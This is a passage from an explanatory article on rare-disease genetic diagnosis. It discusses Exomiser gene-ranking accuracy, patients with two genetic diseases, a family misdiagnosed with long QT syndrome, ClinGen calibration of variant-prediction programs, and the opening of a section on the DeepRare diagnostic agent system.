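| Match for low muscle tone | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Phenotype score, first three terms | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Combined score, first three terms | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Phenotype score, all four terms | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Combined score, all four terms | 0.65 | 0.82 |

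Exomiser ranks the epilepsy gene first when it has three terms. Adding the fourth moves *GAMT* to the top, although Lena's DNA is the same. Sequencing her parents' exomes could also have corrected the list, but the insurer didn't pay for it. Lena's healthy father carries the epilepsy-gene variant, so Exomiser would have dropped that variant before scoring it as a dominant cause.

*An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* tested Exomiser on 134 people with inherited eye disease whose diagnosis was already known. Exomiser ranked the correct variant first in 74% of them when it had their HPO terms, and in 3% when the researchers withheld those terms.

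Comparing HPO terms can also mislead, because opposite features can score as similar. In *Phenotypic spectrum of dual diagnoses in developmental disorders*, Ridsdale, Dickerson and colleagues (2024) found that a standard measure of HPO similarity scores the terms for a small head and a large head at 0.88 out of 1, because both belong to the category of abnormal skull size. Exomiser uses a different measure but the same hierarchy of terms, so it may share this weakness. A physician who sees a high phenotype score should check that the patient has the matched features and not their opposites.

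### How often the causal gene comes first

Tests by Exomiser's developers and users give fairly consistent results when the settings suit the patients.

| Patients with a known diagnosis | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 62 British patients (Genomics England) | 71% | 92% |
| About 200 British patients (Genomics England) | Not given | 81% |
| 134 patients with eye disease | 74% | 94% |

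An independent group obtained much lower figures, with the correct diagnosis first in only 15% of one set of patients and 26% of another. Exomiser's developers replied in a letter, *Evaluation of phenotype-driven gene prioritization methods for Mendelian diseases*, that three of the group's settings differed from theirs. This explanation is plausible because settings have a large effect in other tests. Cooperstein, Marwaha and colleagues (2025), in *An optimized variant prioritization process for rare disease diagnostics*, raised top-10 accuracy from 49.7% to 85.5% for genomes and from 67.3% to 88.2% for exomes by changing the settings. A physician who reads a laboratory report usually can't tell which settings produced the ranking, so a published accuracy figure may not apply to it.

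Sometimes the causal gene isn't on Exomiser's list. Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations*, ran Exomiser with the improved settings on 557 diagnosed patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whom other doctors couldn't diagnose. Of these patients' 579 causal genes, 164 (28%) were missing from the lists. Exomiser probably does better with ordinary patients. In two other groups, *Refined preferences of prioritizers improve intelligent diagnosis for Mendelian diseases* found the causal gene among the first 50 for between 91% and 96% of patients.

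All these tests include only patients who eventually received a diagnosis. Schmidt, Danyel and colleagues (2024) report in *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* that TRANSLATE-NAMSE, a German national programme, found a genetic diagnosis for 499 of 1,577 patients who had exome sequencing, or 32%. If Exomiser's top match were right for 71% of those diagnosed, it would be a confirmed diagnosis for about 23% of everyone sequenced (0.32 × 71%). The top match may also be right for some of the undiagnosed patients without anybody being able to prove it yet, but for most patients it will not turn out to be the answer.

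### Two diseases in one patient

The same tests count a case as a success when the program finds a causal gene, but some patients have two causal genes. Posey, Harel and colleagues (2017), in *Resolution of Disease Phenotypes Resulting from Multilocus Genomic Variation*, reviewed 7,374 consecutive unrelated patients referred to one laboratory for exome sequencing. The laboratory had diagnosed 2,076 of them, and 101 of those (4.9%) had two or more genetic diseases.

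Posey and colleagues used HPO terms to measure how similar the diseases in each pair were. In 50 patients the two diseases affected different organ systems, and their median similarity was 0.21. In another 30 patients the diseases had overlapping features, and their median similarity was 0.36. In an interview titled *Improved Resolution of Disease Phenotypes With Multilocus Genomic Variation*, the researchers explained that doctors may diagnose only one disease when two overlap, and may mistake two distinct diseases for a different condition.

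Later studies give estimates between 2% and 5%.

| Study | Diagnosed patients | With two or more genetic diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Posey and colleagues, 2017 | 2,076 | 4.9% |
| Ridsdale and colleagues, 2024 | 4,484 | 2.7% |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2024 | 499 | 2% |
| Gimeno and colleagues, 2024 | 766 | 4.2% |
| Children's series, September 2026 | 370 | 3.8% |

Gimeno, Tinker and colleagues (2024) studied the Undiagnosed Diseases Network in *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases*. The children's series is *Clinical and genetic spectrum of dual rare genetic diseases*. All these figures are probably too low, because a second disease is found only if someone looks for it. In the British study of developmental disorders that Ridsdale and colleagues used, a further 561 patients, or 12.5% of those diagnosed, had a diagnosis that seemed to explain only part of their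 condition. If all of them had a second genetic disease, which is unlikely, the share would be about 15%.

Exomiser scores one gene at a time against all the patient's features, which puts the second disease at a disadvantage. Suppose a child has eight coded features, six from one disease and two from another, and each disease matches its own features perfectly and the others not at all. With the formula and variant scores used for Lena, the first gene has a phenotype score of 0.75 and a combined score of 0.71, while the second has a phenotype score of 0.25 and a combined score of 0.11. The second gene could easily rank below a gene that has a harmless variant and loosely matches all eight features. If the physician reran Exomiser with only the two unexplained features, the second gene's combined score would rise to 0.92.

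A 13-year-old girl in the study by Ridsdale and colleagues had a similar imbalance. She had a developmental disorder caused by *SETD5* and a second disease caused by *COL4A3*, a gene linked to inherited kidney disease. Nine of her 12 recorded features belonged only to the *SETD5* disorder, and none only to the *COL4A3* disease. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, her features scored 0.445 for *SETD5* and 0.078 for *COL4A3*. A physician using a ranking based on her features would have had almost no reason to look at *COL4A3*.

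Researchers can also score pairs of genes directly. *The multiple de novo copy number variant (MdnCNV) phenomenon* describes a patient with several new missing or extra stretches of DNA. The pair *NSD1* and *SMARCC2* matched the patient's features best, improving on the best single gene by more than 5%. Adding a third gene improved the match by only about 1%. The 5% improvement is modest, and two genes will usually fit a patient better than one because they cover more features. The researchers' stronger argument is that some of the patient's features occur mainly in one disorder and some mainly in the other.

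### When a correct match ends the search too early

One child in the study by Ridsdale and colleagues had Cornelia de Lange syndrome, caused by *HDAC8*, and congenital hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid from birth, caused by *PAX8*. Seven recorded features fitted the syndrome and one fitted the thyroid disease. A physician who finds *HDAC8* at the top of a list, with a pathogenic variant and seven matching features, has a correct diagnosis and may reasonably think the case is solved. But the *HDAC8* result gives no sign of the hypothyroidism, which is treatable. Newborn screening often catches this disease, but there is no such screening for most second diseases.

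The German geneticists who used Face2Gene relied on molecular testing to catch its mistakes. That safeguard does not work here, because the test for the first disease is correctly positive. The error is assuming that this disease explains all the patient's features, and the physician can catch that error only by rechecking the list for features the diagnosis doesn't explain.

Doctors sometimes call a patient's unexpected features a "phenotypic expansion", meaning that the known disease can cause more problems than anybody had realised. For *Phenotypic expansion illuminates multilocus pathogenic variation* (2018), researchers reanalysed the exomes of 106 patients. They found disease-causing variants in more than one gene in 6 of the 19 patients with such features, compared with 2 of the 87 without them. They found no second disease in the other 13 of the 19, so unexpected features justify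 another look at the data but do not establish a second diagnosis.

Symptoms in an organ system that the first disease doesn't normally affect are a particularly good reason to look for a second disease. *CHST3 Skeletal Dysplasia and GRIA3 Neurodevelopmental Disorder*, a case from November 2026, describes a patient who had both an inherited bone disease and a separate disorder of brain development. A diagnosis already known in the family can also hide a second disease. *Co-occurring DMD, GJA1, and novel FYCO1 variants in a proband* describes a child from a family with oculodentodigital dysplasia, which affects the eyes, teeth and fingers. The child had inherited the family's disease but also had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a progressive muscle disease, and a variant in a cataract gene.

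An inheritance pattern that doesn't fit the diagnosis is another warning. A physician should reopen the case if an affected brother lacks the supposed cause, if a healthy parent carries a variant that should cause disease in everyone who has it, or if a recessive disease has only one damaged copy to support it. Large differences within a family are also a warning. In two families in the 2018 study, the researchers found the additional disease in the more severely affected sibling. But an odd pattern doesn't always mean the gene is wrong. Some people carry a disease-causing variant and stay healthy, and Genomics England lists such cases among the diagnoses that Exomiser missed.

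Two diseases together can also make a patient's condition unusually severe or mild. One patient with variants in *ANKRD11* and *PDHA1* had a head circumference 6.83 standard deviations below average, while the averages for patients with only one of these diseases were 1.2 and 4.0 below. Opposite effects may cancel out. Another patient had one disease linked to widely spaced eyes and a second linked to closely spaced eyes, and the doctors recorded no eye abnormality. Ridsdale and colleagues found only two such patients, too few to show that the effects cancelled out. Still, a missing feature is weaker evidence against a diagnosis when the patient may have a second disease.

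### Why the right gene may be missing

When nothing on the list explains the patient's condition, the physician has to consider that the causal gene may be missing from it. Exomiser failed to list 164 causal genes in the study by Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues. Of these, 54 involved structural variants (larger rearrangements of DNA), which the study's data files did not include. Another 50 involved variants outside the protein-coding regions, which Exomiser discards. In 36 cases the family tree was inaccurate, for example because somebody had recorded a mildly affected relative as healthy. A geneticist can prevent that last mistake by examining the parents, but no change to the software would have prevented it.

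Other tests can find some of the variants that Exomiser discards. Faults in splicing, the step in which a cell joins the coding parts of a gene's message, often show up in RNA. *Blood-based RNA-Seq of 5412 individuals with rare disease identifies new candidate diagnoses* combined RNA sequencing with Exomiser and found 39 new candidate diagnoses. A facial match can also help. Schmidt and colleagues describe a patient whose facial features strongly resembled those of Koolen-de Vries syndrome. The match helped them find a small deletion in *KANSL1*, the gene responsible for the syndrome.

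Mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry a variant, can cause a variant to be missed. If 20% of a child's cells carry a change on one of their two copies of a gene, it appears in only about 10% of the DNA fragments that the sequencer reads. Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues removed variants of this kind when they appeared in fewer than 15% of fragments, because many such signals are errors. This filter would have removed the child's variant, but testing another tissue might reveal it more clearly. Parents can be mosaic too. In TRANSLATE-NAMSE, two brothers had the same disease-causing variant in *PUF60*, but neither parent's exome showed it. Most likely, one parent carries it in some eggs or sperm. The diagnosis stands, but the risk to another child is higher than if the variant were truly new.

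A gene can also be missing, or rank very low, because nobody has yet linked it to the disease. About 250 new links between genes and diseases enter the main catalogue each year, according to *Missed diagnoses*, a review of cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. In one patient with fragile bones, Exomiser ranked *KIF5B* low because its databases did not connect the gene to the patient's features. Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues identified the gene with SimPheny, a program that compares a patient with diagnosed patients instead of with disease descriptions. SimPheny ranked the causal gene first in 74.4% of 156 tests, but these included only genes for which it already had another diagnosed patient.

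Reanalysis is the usual remedy for an unsolved case, but it can also help after a first diagnosis. *Never Stop Looking*, a study by a commercial laboratory, found that 0.5% of the laboratory's exome patients later received a second diagnosis because knowledge about a gene had changed. To find such patients, physicians have to keep a case open when the first diagnosis leaves something unexplained.

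Poor coding can push the right gene down the list, as it did for Lena. The physicians in TRANSLATE-NAMSE recorded an average of five HPO terms per patient, whereas patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network had a median of 16. More terms are not always better, because observers disagree about some of them. In *PhenoScore*, Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues (2023) removed terms they considered subjective before training their program.

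Finally, the cause may not be genetic. Exomiser still returns a list for such patients, because every genome contains rare variants that look damaging. Schmidt and colleagues built a model, YieldPred, that uses a patient's features to estimate the chance that exome sequencing will find a cause. It gave a higher estimate to a solved patient than to an unsolved one about 67% of the time. That may help set a family's expectations, but it is too weak to rule a genetic cause in or out. A patient can also have a genetic disease and another condition that no identifiable genetic change explains, as did about one in ten of the patients with exactly two diagnoses in the study by Gimeno and colleagues.

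### How national programmes review the list

TRANSLATE-NAMSE gave the decision to teams from several medical specialties at ten German university hospitals. A team first reviewed the patient's records and then chose the tests, recommending exome sequencing only if a genetic cause was plausible and the exome was the most suitable test. After sequencing, the team discussed the variants together with all the other findings, and could order further tests when a variant was uncertain. A cardiologist or neurologist on the team may notice that a finding doesn't fit the proposed disease, which a geneticist working alone from a ranked list could miss.

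Further tests of methylation, proteins or RNA in 18 patients settled some of the doubtful cases. Methylation patterns showed that three variants were pathogenic and one was probably benign, and a protein study confirmed the cause in a fifth patient. RNA sequencing of 13 unsolved cases found nothing.

For patients who agreed to it, the researchers also added GestaltMatcher's facial scores to the ranking. Among 94 patients with a diagnosis, the correct gene was in the top ten for 48% using only predicted damage to the gene, 68% after adding HPO terms, and 82% after adding facial scores as well. The combined ranking was better, but these percentages don't measure how much the meetings contributed. The 32% diagnosis rate doesn't either, because every patient who had an exome had gone through a team, leaving no comparison group.

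Reviewers at Genomics England have measured more directly what people change. In *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser*, Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 24,015 unsolved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, Britain's first large sequencing programme for patients. They kept only candidates that the software had classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and that fitted the patient's main features. Genomics England's clinical scientists and geneticists then reviewed the remaining 725.

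| Reviewers' conclusion | Candidates |
|---|---|
| New diagnosis | 463 |
| Variant of uncertain significance | 153 |
| Sequencing error, no real variant | 109 |

The reviewers therefore declined to confirm 36% of the software's best candidates. For 109 of these candidates, the reviewers could see that the variant wasn't there just by looking at the underlying DNA reads.

The same study shows how relying on a first clinical impression can lead people to miss a correct answer. In 330 of the 463 new diagnoses, the original analysis had detected the variant but passed over it because the gene was not on the panel, the list of genes chosen for the patient's suspected type of disease. For 205 of these, the link between gene and disease was known at the time. Exomiser's top match for one patient classified as having a mitochondrial disorder (a fault in the cell's energy supply) was a new variant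 in *MORC2*, a gene that causes a disorder of brain development.

Genomics England now uses both methods because each finds cases the other misses. In its test of about 200 solved cases, the panels identified 72% of the diagnoses and Exomiser's top five identified 81%. Together they identified 90%, but reviewers had to consider five or six variants per patient instead of the one or two the panels produced.

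Reviewing that many variants for every unsolved patient takes a long time, so Vestito and colleagues propose flagging a gene in a repeat analysis only if its variant score is above 0.8, its phenotype score has risen by 0.2 since the last analysis, and the software classes the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. In 37 cases solved through newly discovered links, this rule found 82% of the diagnoses, and 88% of the variants it flagged were correct. It misses patients whose recorded features don't resemble the new disease closely enough, which is another reason to update the HPO terms before each reanalysis.

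Solve-RD, a European project, adds the patient's own doctor to the review. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes a search of 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease. A panel of disease experts assessed the results in bulk, then the clinician or researcher who had submitted each case assessed its variants individually. By publication, the reviewers had solved 120 cases, about one in five of those in which the software had found a candidate, and were still investigating others.

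## A misdiagnosed family and the limits on software evidence about variants

Exomiser can rank the right gene first, but someone still has to decide whether the variant in that gene causes disease. In a case published in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* in 2016, doctors got that decision wrong for more than 20 members of one family because they trusted a genetic test result too much. No AI ranking was involved, but physicians can trust a top match too much in the same way.

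### A sudden death and the wrong explanation

A 13-year-old boy died suddenly, and the autopsy did not seem to explain why. Because his relatives might have had the same hidden disease, doctors tested his living brother and found a rare variant, V133I, in the gene *KCNQ1*. This gene carries the instructions for a potassium channel that helps the heart reset electrically after each beat. Damaging variants in the gene cause one form of long QT syndrome, in which the reset takes too long. The delay usually appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a long QT interval and can lead to a fatal heart rhythm.

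The testing company's database listed the variant as a cause of serious disease, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine*. A surgeon implanted a defibrillator in the brother's chest to shock his heart out of any dangerous rhythm. Doctors then tested the father's side of the family and diagnosed long QT syndrome in more than 20 relatives. The defibrillator has since given the brother two shocks he didn't need, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges*.

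The family came to doubt the diagnosis and went to the Mayo Clinic for a second opinion, according to Fox News' *Boy’s cardiac death led to misuse of genetic test, study says*. Michael Ackerman, a genetic cardiologist there, soon doubted it too. None of the relatives who came had symptoms of long QT syndrome or showed signs of it on an ECG, at rest or on a treadmill.

Ackerman's team then tested the dead boy's DNA, which nobody had done before. He didn't carry V133I. The team also produced the altered channel in laboratory cells, where it worked normally. Finally, they sequenced the boy's exome and compared it with those of his healthy parents. This narrowed more than 100,000 variants to one, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *One family’s story of misdiagnosis reveals harsh reality* (2016). The variant was new in the boy and lay in *DES*, the gene for desmin, a protein in heart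 muscle fibres. He had died of a heart muscle disease that no one else in the family had. Correcting the diagnosis had taken about five years.

### What the doctors could have noticed

In WTVR's *A hidden risk of genetic testing* (2016), Ackerman names two mistakes. The first was that nobody tested the boy. When one parent carries a variant, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the brother's result left about an even chance that the boy had V133I. Testing more relatives could not show whether the variant causes disease. Twenty positive results show only that it runs in the family, though each one may have looked like another case of the disease.

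The second mistake was to accept the result although the relatives had no clinical signs. A normal ECG does not rule out long QT syndrome. Ono, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Precision Cardiology*, point out that some patients have a QT interval similar to that of people without the condition. But each additional carrier with normal results strengthens the evidence that the variant is harmless. Suppose 40% of people with a harmful variant have normal results both at rest and on a treadmill (an invented figure). One carrier's normal results would then mean little, but the chance that five carriers would all have normal results is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The real chance would be higher, because the relatives share one variant, which could be mild. Even so, a whole family of healthy carriers was a strong reason to question the report.

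The Genetic Literacy Project also writes that heart monitoring had shown a "blip" in the brother. If so, a minor irregularity may have seemed to confirm the genetic result. The Mayo team found that every family member had a normal QT interval.

Ackerman and his colleagues concluded that doctors should avoid surrogate testing, which means testing a relative's DNA to explain a death. Other guidance leaves some room for it. The *2020 APHRS/HRS expert consensus statement on the investigation of decedents* recommends examining parents, siblings and children when the dead person has no specific diagnosis. A relative who shows signs of disease can then be the first to have a DNA test. According to *Brugada syndrome in the forensic field*, family evaluations can find an inherited heart condition in a quarter of previously unsuspected relatives. These positions are compatible if doctors examine relatives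 first. A relative with signs of disease is a patient in their own right, and a variant found in that person could explain those signs. The brother's variant could only have explained the boy's death, but the boy didn't have it.

A laboratory report and an AI shortlist can mislead in similar ways. Both depend on reference data that the physician rarely sees, and both give a short answer that can influence every later decision. The Genetic Literacy Project cites a 2016 estimate that people carry an average of 54 variants that databases list as pathogenic, of which 41 almost certainly are not. Databases have improved since then. The laboratory report may be harder to question because a shortlist shows alternatives, while the brother's doctors had only one variant and one disease to consider.

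### How many points a prediction can earn

The ACMG/AMP criteria now guard against this kind of error by requiring laboratories to combine several kinds of evidence. These include how common the variant is, whether it is new in the child, whether affected relatives carry it, how the altered protein behaves in experiments, and how a prediction program rates the variant.

Laboratories grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. In the points version of the criteria, these grades add 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and evidence that the variant is harmless subtracts points. A variant with 6 to 9 points is classified as likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more as pathogenic. A variant with 0 to 5 points is classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

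Each point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by the same factor. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses a starting probability of 10% and a factor of 350 for very strong evidence. Because very strong evidence is worth eight points, one point multiplies the odds by the eighth root of 350, or about 2.1. After n points, the odds are

(1/9) × 350^(n/8).

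Six points give odds of about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Ten points give more than 99%.

Suppose Lena's second *GAMT* variant is a missense variant, which swaps one building block of the protein for another, and the prediction program REVEL scores it 0.95 out of 1. In ClinGen's calibration, that score counts as strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic, the highest level any prediction program could provide.

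| Evidence | Points | Running total | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL score of 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 68% | Uncertain |
| Inherited from the parent who does not carry her pathogenic variant | 2 | 6 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| High guanidinoacetate in the blood | 1 | 7 | 95% | Likely pathogenic |

If the prediction were the only evidence, about one such variant in three would be harmless. The tests of Lena's blood and her parents provide evidence that the program doesn't have. A well-validated laboratory test that shows normal protein function can also count as strong evidence against disease, worth −4 points, enough to cancel even a REVEL score of 0.95. The Mayo team's experiment with the V133I channel gave this kind of evidence.

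### How ClinGen calibrated the programs

The original 2015 criteria let prediction programs contribute only one point, and only when several agreed, according to *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*. PP3 and BP4 are the codes for computational evidence for and against disease. Agreement was a poor safeguard because many programs use overlapping information. The cut-offs that developers recommended were also far too lenient. ClinGen, an American programme that sets standards for interpreting genes and variants, therefore measured how strong the evidence from each score was.

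Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, set score thresholds for each grade of evidence for 13 programs. They collected 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified, excluding those that developers were known to have used for training. They then moved a narrow window along each program's scale and calculated the share of variants in the window that caused disease, correcting for how rare disease-causing variants are in the population. A score qualified for a grade only if the cautious end of the estimated range reached the required level. They then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants classified later.

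| Grade | Points | REVEL score required | Probability from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 0.644 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.773 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 0.932 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | Not reached | 98% |

These probabilities are lower than those in Lena's table because Pejaver and colleagues started from 4.4%, the share of rare missense variants in disease genes that they estimated to be harmful. Their factor for very strong evidence was correspondingly larger, at 1,124, so six points still correspond to 90%.

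The older cut-offs, set by the programs' developers, performed badly. Three popular programs, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, flagged between 29% and 65% of rare missense variants in a population database as damaging. A damaging result from any one of them, or from all three together, was worth less than one point. A CADD score of 20, the developer's cut-off, was moderate evidence that a variant is harmless.

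*Assessment of the evidence yield* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one strong-scoring rare variant per person, with a range from zero to four. Some geneticists had worried that the new rules would produce too many strong results, but this number is low enough to be useful. Still, many of these people will have had a strong-scoring variant unrelated to their disease, so physicians can expect to sometimes find one in a gene that doesn't fit the patient.

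AlphaMissense, a newer program from Google DeepMind, predicts the effect of missense variants with a model derived from one that predicts protein structures. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, calibrated it along with two other newer programs, ESM1b and VARITY. Pejaver reports in *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* that all three provided strong evidence for pathogenicity, though sometimes for few variants, and improved at best modestly on the programs ClinGen already recommended.

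The choice of program can still change an individual result. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* looked at 2,180 VUS for which existing programs had supplied evidence of pathogenicity. AlphaMissense gave the same result for 75% of them but predicted that 15% were benign. A laboratory that tried several programs and reported the score most suggestive of pathogenicity would overstate the evidence. Pejaver and colleagues recommend choosing a single program before seeing any results.

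The same score may also mean different things in different genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* sets separate thresholds for individual genes, or for similar parts of several proteins, and recalculates each variant's points with all other evidence unchanged. A physician who questions a borderline classification can ask whether ClinGen's experts have published rules for the gene.

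### A matching phenotype and evidence counted twice

A patient's phenotype also counts as evidence under the criteria, normally at the supporting level (one point), when it is highly specific for a disease with a single genetic cause. Lena's high guanidinoacetate qualifies because it points directly to a failure of *GAMT*. Her developmental delay would not, since variants in hundreds of genes can cause it.

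One proposal is to let facial-analysis scores count towards this criterion. A score is at least consistent, whereas two geneticists may disagree about a face. But to count for a point, it would have to multiply the odds of disease by at least 2.1, as REVEL scores did. Face2Gene lists Angelman syndrome for 83% of unaffected people, so its presence on the list multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.83, or 1.2, which is too little. The program hardly ever suggests Treacher Collins syndrome for unaffected people, so that suggestion could easily meet the threshold.

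Unaffected people are also the wrong comparison for most patients who have sequencing. A laboratory needs to know how often the score is high in patients who have a harmless variant in the gene and a different disease. The girl with *CDK13*-related disorder had a higher facial score for Kabuki syndrome than the boy who had it. If she had also carried a rare but harmless variant in a Kabuki gene, her score would have made that variant seem to be the cause of her condition. The criterion also requires a match that singles out one gene, but Kabuki syndrome has two known genes and Noonan syndrome has many.

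A facial score would also make it easier to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a variant has four points from REVEL, and the laboratory adds one because the geneticist described a typical face. The total of five leaves the variant uncertain, with about an 81% probability of being pathogenic. If the laboratory adds another point for a high facial-analysis score, the variant becomes likely pathogenic, with an apparent probability of 90%. But the geneticist's description and the facial-analysis score are based on the same face, so the second point adds little or no new information.

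Ranking programs carry a similar risk. Exomiser's rank already reflects both predicted damage and the phenotype, so a laboratory that treated a high rank as evidence, and then gave points for REVEL and for the phenotype, would count both twice. A high rank is only a reason to examine a variant, and so is a finding by an AI tool during reanalysis, as at Boston Children's Hospital. REVEL and BayesDel both incorporate scores from other prediction programs, so their agreement with those programs is partly built in. Pejaver and colleagues tested a version of BayesDel that leaves out how common a variant is, a sensible precaution because laboratories already count rarity under a separate criterion.

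A physician can unintentionally start the double counting. If a facial match leads the physician to write "typical features of Kabuki syndrome" on the test request, the laboratory may award a phenotype point for what is actually the program's output. If the physician instead lists the findings and states which came from software, the laboratory can count each one once.

### Version 4.0 and the 2026 statement on uncertain variants

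The label VUS covers such a wide range of probabilities that it gives a physician little help in deciding which variants deserve more work. Version 4.0 of the criteria is meant to divide the class into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high, each with a fixed range of points, and to make the points system part of the standard. Early in 2026, ACMG's *Points to Consider Statements* listed version 4.0 as due for release soon. The college's statement on reporting VUS, which ACMG (2026) announced on 1 July, still describes it as "upcoming". Some laboratories already use their own subclasses, which the current criteria permit, but one laboratory's VUS-high may not match another's.

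In that statement, Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting a VUS when it is relevant to the patient's symptoms. They generally recommend against reporting one when the person has neither symptoms nor a family history of genetic disease. For exomes and genomes, they advise laboratories to leave out a VUS that fits the phenotype poorly, or move it to a less prominent part of the report. The statement is voluntary guidance. In the 828-respondent survey behind it, patients and their advocates generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain results in more situations than clinicians and laboratory staff did.

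Under this guidance, the brother's report might still have included V133I. He had no confirmed disease, but Mighton and colleagues make an exception for people whose family history strongly suggests a genetic cause, and his brother's sudden death at 13 might well qualify. The guidance would have helped more by encouraging the laboratory to label the variant's subclass and recommend specific follow-up. It also treats testing after death as symptomatic testing, so a laboratory could have reported a relevant VUS from the dead boy's DNA.

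Mighton and colleagues suggest testing relatives to gather evidence about a VUS. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* (von Hardenberg, Klefenz and colleagues, 2024) states that a VUS should currently have no clinical consequences and should not lead to testing of family members. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the tests have different purposes. A laboratory may test a healthy uncle to learn whether the variant is harmless, but while the variant remains uncertain, his doctor can't use the same result to diagnose him. In the Mayo family, doctors diagnosed relatives on the basis of a variant, even though the relatives' good health should have cast doubt on its meaning.

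Ancestry affects how often physicians face this uncertainty. Mighton and colleagues report that people from groups underrepresented in genetic research receive more VUS, because laboratories have less data to help them recognise harmless variants. WTVR also cites a study that found that people of African ancestry had a greater risk of genetic misdiagnosis of an inherited heart muscle disease.

### When the report and the patient disagree

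Clinicians first need to check whether the report describes the right variant. *Clinical Genome Sequencing* recounts the case of a 14-year-old athlete with suspected long QT syndrome. In her report, a variant in *SCN5A*, another long QT gene, was confused with a published one. The two had the same short name but were in alternative versions of one section of the gene. Further tests located her variant correctly and also found it in her mother. It was ultimately classified as benign.

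If the variant has been identified correctly, the physician should look for the disease it is supposed to cause. Long QT syndrome calls for an ECG at rest and during exercise, and a *GAMT* variant calls for a blood test. Where possible, the person with the disease should have the DNA test before healthy relatives do, even if that person has died and only stored tissue remains.

The physician can then ask the laboratory which criteria it applied, how many points each contributed and when it last reviewed the variant. Suppose a variant has exactly six points, one of them given because the request form listed "long QT syndrome". If the ECGs are normal, that point should no longer count, and the variant drops to five points and becomes uncertain. An older report may also predate the calibrated thresholds. In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, Dubé,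 Kim and colleagues (2026) applied these thresholds to VUS that laboratories had already reported to patients.

More tests may settle the matter. Mighton and colleagues list tests of parents, RNA, methylation and enzymes, and they encourage laboratories to ask clinicians for the results. This feedback matters because most variants are very rare. ClinVar, the public database of classifications, holds more than four million variants, and for 78% of them only one laboratory has submitted an entry, which suggests most of these have been seen in just one person. For many variants, one physician's careful examination may be a large share of the evidence. Mighton and colleagues also give the highest priority for updated reports to variants that lose a pathogenic classification, because doctors don't expect that change. The physician should make sure relatives hear about the change too.

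While the question is open, treatment should depend on how much harm it would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Ono and colleagues write that beta-blockers and precautions such as avoiding medicines that lengthen the QT interval successfully treat most patients with long QT syndrome. They reserve defibrillators for patients with high-risk clinical features. Stopping a medicine after a normal evaluation is far easier than removing a defibrillator.

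A report can be right even when the patient is healthy, because some people carry a harmful variant and never fall ill, or fall ill later. Ono and colleagues think that researchers have probably overestimated the share of carriers who develop long QT syndrome, because they mostly sequenced people who already had it. One normal ECG is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a variant supported by ten points of independent evidence.

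The clinical diagnosis is not always more reliable, either. *Genetic Reassessment Reveals Catecholaminergic Polymorphic Ventricular Tachycardia in Sisters* describes two sisters whose doctors had diagnosed long QT syndrome. According to the report, the QT interval often lengthens temporarily after a cardiac arrest, so early ECGs can mislead. One sister's later ECGs were consistently normal, but she had symptoms on exertion. Because this didn't fit the diagnosis, her doctors ordered updated genetic testing, which found a likely pathogenic variant in *RYR2*. Variants in that gene can cause a different rhythm disorder, which exercise can trigger. She stayed on her beta-blocker, but patients with that disorder often need additional treatment.

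## DeepRare: an AI that outperformed physicians and cites its evidence

A physician who overrides a program assumes that their own judgment is more accurate for that patient. That assumption is harder to defend with DeepRare, a diagnostic system developed in Shanghai. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) compared DeepRare with five experienced physicians, and it ranked the correct disease first more often than they did. It also cites sources for the diseases it suggests. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

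### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare's central large language model directs several specialised programs, called agents, which together use more than 40 tools and sources of information. The default model is DeepSeek-V3, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The agents store their findings in a shared memory that starts out empty, and the central model uses this memory to decide what to do next.

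If Lena's paediatrician pastes in a clinic letter, one agent converts it into HPO terms and drops any phrase that doesn't closely match a standard term. Physicians who checked this step on 366 records judged 13% of the results incorrect. In one record, the agent noted a baby's low blood sugar but not that it kept recurring. The central model can still read the original letter, which should limit the effect of these errors.

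Other agents then gather evidence. One searches the web, medical journals and rare-disease databases, and a smaller language model summarises the results. Another searches the records of 67,795 earlier patients for people with similar features. A third runs two older ranking programs and prompts a language model for five possible diagnoses. The central model uses all this evidence to draft a list of five diagnoses. If the patient's exome has been sequenced, Exomiser ranks the genes, and the central model is instructed to prioritise those results when it revises its list.

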